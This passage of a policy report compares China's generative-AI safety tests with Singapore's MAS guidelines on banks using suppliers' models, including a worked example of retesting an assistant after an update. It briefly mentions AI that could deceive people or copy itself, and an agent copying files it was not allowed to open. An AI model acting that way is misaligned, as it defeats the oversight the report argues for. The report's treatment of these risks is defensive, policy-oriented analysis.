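In a note on its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed more regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components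 and weak safeguards. The 2025 standard already covers all three in some form, so Wang's remarks suggest that practice has not caught up with the rules.

In the same report, Li Yangchun, of a state research institute that helped write the framework, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. This would address the main weakness of self-assessment, especially if the third parties wrote their own questions.

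Chinese developers' clearest public step on severe risks is a set of industry safety commitments. 汪 (2025) reports in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* that CAICT, a state research institute, launched the commitments with several partners in July 2025. They extended an earlier set from December 2024 by adding the prevention of risks from frontier AI, and CAICT planned to promote them through disclosure and testing. Signing shows that a company accepts the goal, but not whether its latest model could help someone make a biological weapon. To judge that, outsiders would need results like those Anthropic and OpenAI publish in their system cards, though even those are incomplete.

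In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* argued that companies need a dynamic view of AI safety, because new abilities and uses keep creating new risks while testing gets harder.

### Routine tests and severe risks

The Chinese system's greatest strength is that it makes testing an ordinary part of running a service. Even a small company without a safety team can see which risks to cover, how many questions to write and what score it needs. The limit on needless refusals is particularly good, because a company judged only on harmful answers has an incentive to block too much. The EU's Code of Practice calls for deeper assessments, but only from the few companies with the most capable models.

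Critics can fairly object that the standard also serves censorship. Sheehan and Singer point to the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. In its introduction to a draft of a related standard on training data, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule. A model may therefore score highly partly because it avoids racist abuse and partly because it avoids criticising the government, and the published pass marks do not separate the two.

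The test is only partly political. Only three of the 31 risks are plainly about protecting the state and its unity, and they account for 150 of the 1,130 questions required at minimum. Discrimination accounts for three times as many. But political risks do get extra attention. Each needs at least 50 questions, compared with 20 for privacy, and at least 200 keywords, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination. Most subjects in the bank of questions that a model should answer also concern China.

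The neglect of severe risks is more serious. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A careful company could add questions about these under national security or illegal content, but it could also pass without them. The 2024 document had a clause telling companies to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard dropped that clause, which may have changed little in practice because no test came with it. Companies now find these dangers mainly in version 3.0 of the framework, which covers some of them in more detail but is voluntary.

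This may change for agents. In July 2026 China's standards authority approved work on a compulsory national standard for agent safety, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a bulletin from a national research centre on industrial cybersecurity. The government also said it would speed up work on a general AI law. A useful standard for agents would need a different kind of test, in which assessors give the system tools and a realistic task and record what it does. A bank of questions tests only what a model writes, and an agent can write an acceptable answer while copying files it was not supposed to open.

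## Singapore's banks and models supplied by others

Unlike a Chinese developer whose model fails the registration test, a bank that rents a model from a supplier can't retrain it. The bank also can't inspect the model's weights, and the supplier can replace the model with a new version while the bank's customers are using it. The bank is still accountable to those customers and to its regulator.

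The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, addresses this situation in its Guidelines on AI Risk Management, which it proposed on 13 November 2025 (Mondo Visione, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management*, 2025) and issued in final form on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, and set out what MAS expects of the firms it supervises. Breaking them is not in itself an offence, but it can count against a firm in MAS's assessment.

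None of the guidelines had taken effect by December 2026. The draft had offered a 12-month transition, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that Sections 3 and 4 of the final version apply from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 from 7 October 2028. The later sections include the controls over an AI system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. These controls matter most when a supplier changes a model. If the length of tasks that models can manage keeps doubling every 131 days, METR's middle estimate, it will double between five and six times before these controls apply.

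### What MAS asks of a bank

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* lists four parts of the draft, all kept in the final guidelines: oversight, risk management systems, life cycle controls, and the staff and technology to carry them out. The details in the table come from summaries of the draft, and MAS may have reworded some of them since. Bird & Bird's *Singapore* covers the inventory and the rating; Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*, monitoring and change control; and Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), testing and contingency plans. The last column is an inference.

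| Step | What the draft asks for | Difficulty with a supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | An accurate, current list of AI uses, systems and models | A software supplier may add AI to a product the bank already has |
| Rating | A consistent rating of each use by its impact, its complexity and the bank's reliance on it | The bank may know little about how the model works |
| Testing before use | Tests on the bank's own data, and extra tests to compensate for what the supplier doesn't disclose | The bank can test only what the model does, not how the supplier built it |
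| Monitoring | Detection of drift (a gradual change in inputs or results), with triggers for a warning | An update can change the results overnight |
| Change control | Rules on which changes require a new validation | The supplier makes the change and chooses the date |
| Replacement | A contingency plan, and the ability to turn the system off | A substitute model needs tests of its own |

The rating determines how much of this a bank has to do. A tool that summarises internal meetings might rate low, because an employee who was there can correct it. An assistant that tells customers what a loan will cost would rate much higher. Bird & Bird notes that the draft set stricter standards for AI that deals with customers.

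Under the final guidelines, a bank is accountable for the AI in its services even if a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The bank's contract with the supplier is therefore one of its main safeguards. Lexplosion Solutions mentions rights to audit the supplier, but a large AI company may not grant these to a small customer. A right to advance notice of updates is easier for the supplier to grant and probably more useful to the bank.

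ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's securities industry, supported MAS's aims but objected that the draft could duplicate firms' existing processes and that AI embedded in suppliers' services is hard to deal with. The second objection is strong, because a bank can't list a model in its payroll software if it doesn't know the model is there. But this supports making suppliers disclose their use of AI, and asking them again when contracts come up for renewal, more than it supports leaving such systems out of the inventory.

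### Generative AI and agents

The draft named risks of generative AI including prompt injection, poisoned data that corrupts a model's answers, leaks of customer data to outside tools, and copyright infringement. The final guidelines also cover AI agents, but MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on them would be useful.

The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use AI agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, warned in June that the risks from such agents can "materialise at great speed".

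In July MAS and a group of financial and technology companies published a white paper on safeguards that operate while an agent is working. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the reasoning is that agents act too fast for people to step in, so software has to keep them within limits the bank has set in advance. Such limits also help with supplier updates. If the bank's own software blocks transfers above $500, it still blocks them after the supplier replaces the model.

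### Evidence that a supplied model can change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the first version of the paper, accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

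The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon found a flaw in the test. All 500 numbers were prime. The March version nearly always called a number prime and the June version nearly always called it composite, so neither was working out whether the number was prime. Both habits would score about 50 per cent on an even mix of prime and composite numbers. Many of the programming answers had failed only because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, which does not mean it had become less capable.

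Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent. They attributed part of the fall to the June version responding less well when asked to reason step by step.

The criticism is right about ability, but changes in a model's output still matter to deployers. If a bank's software expects plain code and receives code with formatting marks, the service breaks, however good the code is. The episode also shows that a badly balanced set of test questions can make a change in how a model tends to answer look like a collapse in its ability. A bank that writes its own tests can easily make the same mistake.

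One update can also make a model better at some things and worse at others. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 improved its answers to people in distress but slightly raised its hallucination rate. A bank that read only about the improvement would have missed the higher hallucination rate, which mattered more for questions about fees.

Many suppliers let customers keep using an older version of a model for a while. This gives a bank time to test, but the supplier still decides when to withdraw the old version. For example, developers who built products on GPT-4o are due to lose access to it in January 2027.

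### An update to a customer-service assistant

Suppose a bank's assistant answers 200,000 questions a month about cards, fees and loans, and gets 95 per cent of them right. It can also block a lost card. The assistant runs on a supplier's model, and the supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new version.

The bank first has to decide how large a fall in accuracy would be material. MAS takes a principles-based approach and leaves such numbers to each firm. At 95 per cent accuracy, the assistant already gives 10,000 wrong answers a month, and every percentage point lost adds 2,000. If one wrong answer in 20 needs staff to correct it, a fall of two points adds 200 cases a month. The complaints team could only just handle that, so the bank sets its limit at two points.

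The next step is to work out how many questions it takes to detect such a fall. Let *p*₁ be the old accuracy and *p*₂ the new one. If the bank accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching a real fall, each version has to answer about

*n* = 6.18 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

questions, where 6.18 follows from the two chosen percentages.

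| Fall in accuracy | Questions for each version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | 6,400 |
| 95% to 93% | 1,740 |
| 95% to 90% | 340 |

A test of 100 questions would detect a two-point fall only about one time in seven.

The bank can save work by giving both versions the same questions and counting only those on which the two differ. If 4 per cent of the answers go from right to wrong and 2 per cent go from wrong to right, about 930 questions are enough. To do this, the bank has to collect and grade the old version's answers before the supplier withdraws that version.

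Accuracy is only one of the tests that the bank reruns.

| Test | What the bank looks for | Limit in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Its own customers' questions | Overall accuracy | No fall of two points or more |
| Each language separately | A fall that the average hides | No fall of five points or more |
| Questions on fraud and debt | Answers that could cause serious loss | None in 3,000 |
| Card blocking | The right card blocked, every time | No failures in 200 |
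| Prompt injection and requests for other people's data | Leaks and unauthorised actions | No more successes than before |
| Handover to staff | Customers passed on too rarely or too often | Within the call centre's capacity |

The language test is included because overall accuracy can hide poor performance in one language. If 5 per cent of questions are in Tamil and accuracy on those drops from 95 to 75 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. Testing about 50 Tamil questions would usually reveal the problem, but checking for rare errors takes far more. The bank must check 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous.

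In this example the new version is almost as accurate as the old one, at 94.6 per cent, and passes in every language. But in 6 of the 200 card tests it words its command slightly differently, so the bank's software doesn't recognise it and the card stays active. The bank keeps the old version until its engineers have corrected the software and the testers have repeated the card and injection tests.

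If the supplier had changed the model without notice, the bank would have had to find out from live conversations. Staff who grade 250 answers a day would need a week to grade the 1,740 required to detect a two-point fall in accuracy, and during that week the fall would produce about 930 additional wrong answers. They would notice a five-point fall in under two days.

The bank also has to decide who can turn the assistant off. MAS leaves that choice to the bank, although it expects the board and senior management to assign clear accountability, and the draft asked for the ability to deactivate a system. A sensible arrangement would let either the manager on duty or the bank's independent risk team suspend the assistant without a meeting. A delay could leave stolen cards active, while an unnecessary suspension would lengthen telephone queues for an afternoon. Restarting the assistant should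 require the risk team's consent. The executive who owns the service should not be able to overrule a suspension alone, because that person is usually judged on how much the service saves.

The bank also needs a working fallback. If it dismissed most of its call-centre staff when it launched the assistant, it would struggle to suspend the assistant because too few people would be left to take customers' calls.

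### What banks do in practice

MAS reviewed banks' practice before it wrote the guidelines, and published the results as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The paper covers inventories, ratings of importance, validation, monitoring and change control. It has nine pages on how banks develop models and only about one on third-party AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists third-party AI as one of four key expectations in the final guidelines. The MAS review describes good practice at selected banks, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary firm does.

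A broader British survey, by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, also dates from 2024. It found that a third of the AI uses reported by financial firms came from third parties. About 46 per cent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34 per cent said they understood it completely. The regulators linked the partial understanding mainly to models from outside suppliers. Because firms assessed themselves and may not realise when they don't understand a model, their actual understanding could be worse. Neither source measures how often firms notice that a supplier's model has changed, which is the figure a regulator would most need.

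In March 2026 MAS published an AI risk management toolkit that a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms had helped to write. The toolkit's handbook for executives sets out 17 considerations, including how to assess a vendor and how to review a system after launch, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. Four days after the toolkit came out, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on safeguards for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

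### The cost to small firms

Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft guidelines as less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but likely to require major compliance work. A large bank can handle this work. If a grader needs two minutes for each answer, checking 930 answers takes 31 hours, and repeating the check for four updates a year takes about 124 hours.

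For a small insurance broker whose chatbot handles 2,000 questions a month, a two-point fall in accuracy would mean 40 more wrong answers a month, and the test to detect the fall would use almost half a month's worth of questions. MAS's draft allowed for such cases by scaling a firm's duties to its use of AI, from baseline policies to full life cycle controls, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

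The easier alternative is to trust the supplier. This is reasonable for testing whether a model is vulnerable to prompt injection or will help with weapons, which a supplier can do far better than a broker can. But no supplier tests whether its model quotes the broker's policy terms correctly, and a supplier's published average scores may rise while the model gets worse at that task. The supplier also has a commercial interest in describing every update as an improvement.

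A small firm should therefore test the few answers that only it can check and that would hurt a customer most if wrong, perhaps with 50 questions on its own prices, exclusions and claims. It should rerun them before every update, and not let the chatbot take any action that staff cannot reverse. Fifty questions take less than two hours to grade and will catch a model that has started to misquote every excess, though they won't detect a small loss of accuracy.

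Small firms could also share the work of testing, since many use the same few models for similar tasks. An industry body could run a common test on each new version and publish the results, and each firm could add questions about its own products. A shared test would also help MAS. If dozens of firms rely on one supplier, a bad update reaches all of them on the same day. Each firm's inventory lists only its own exposure, but MAS could compare the inventories to see how many firms depend on the same supplier.
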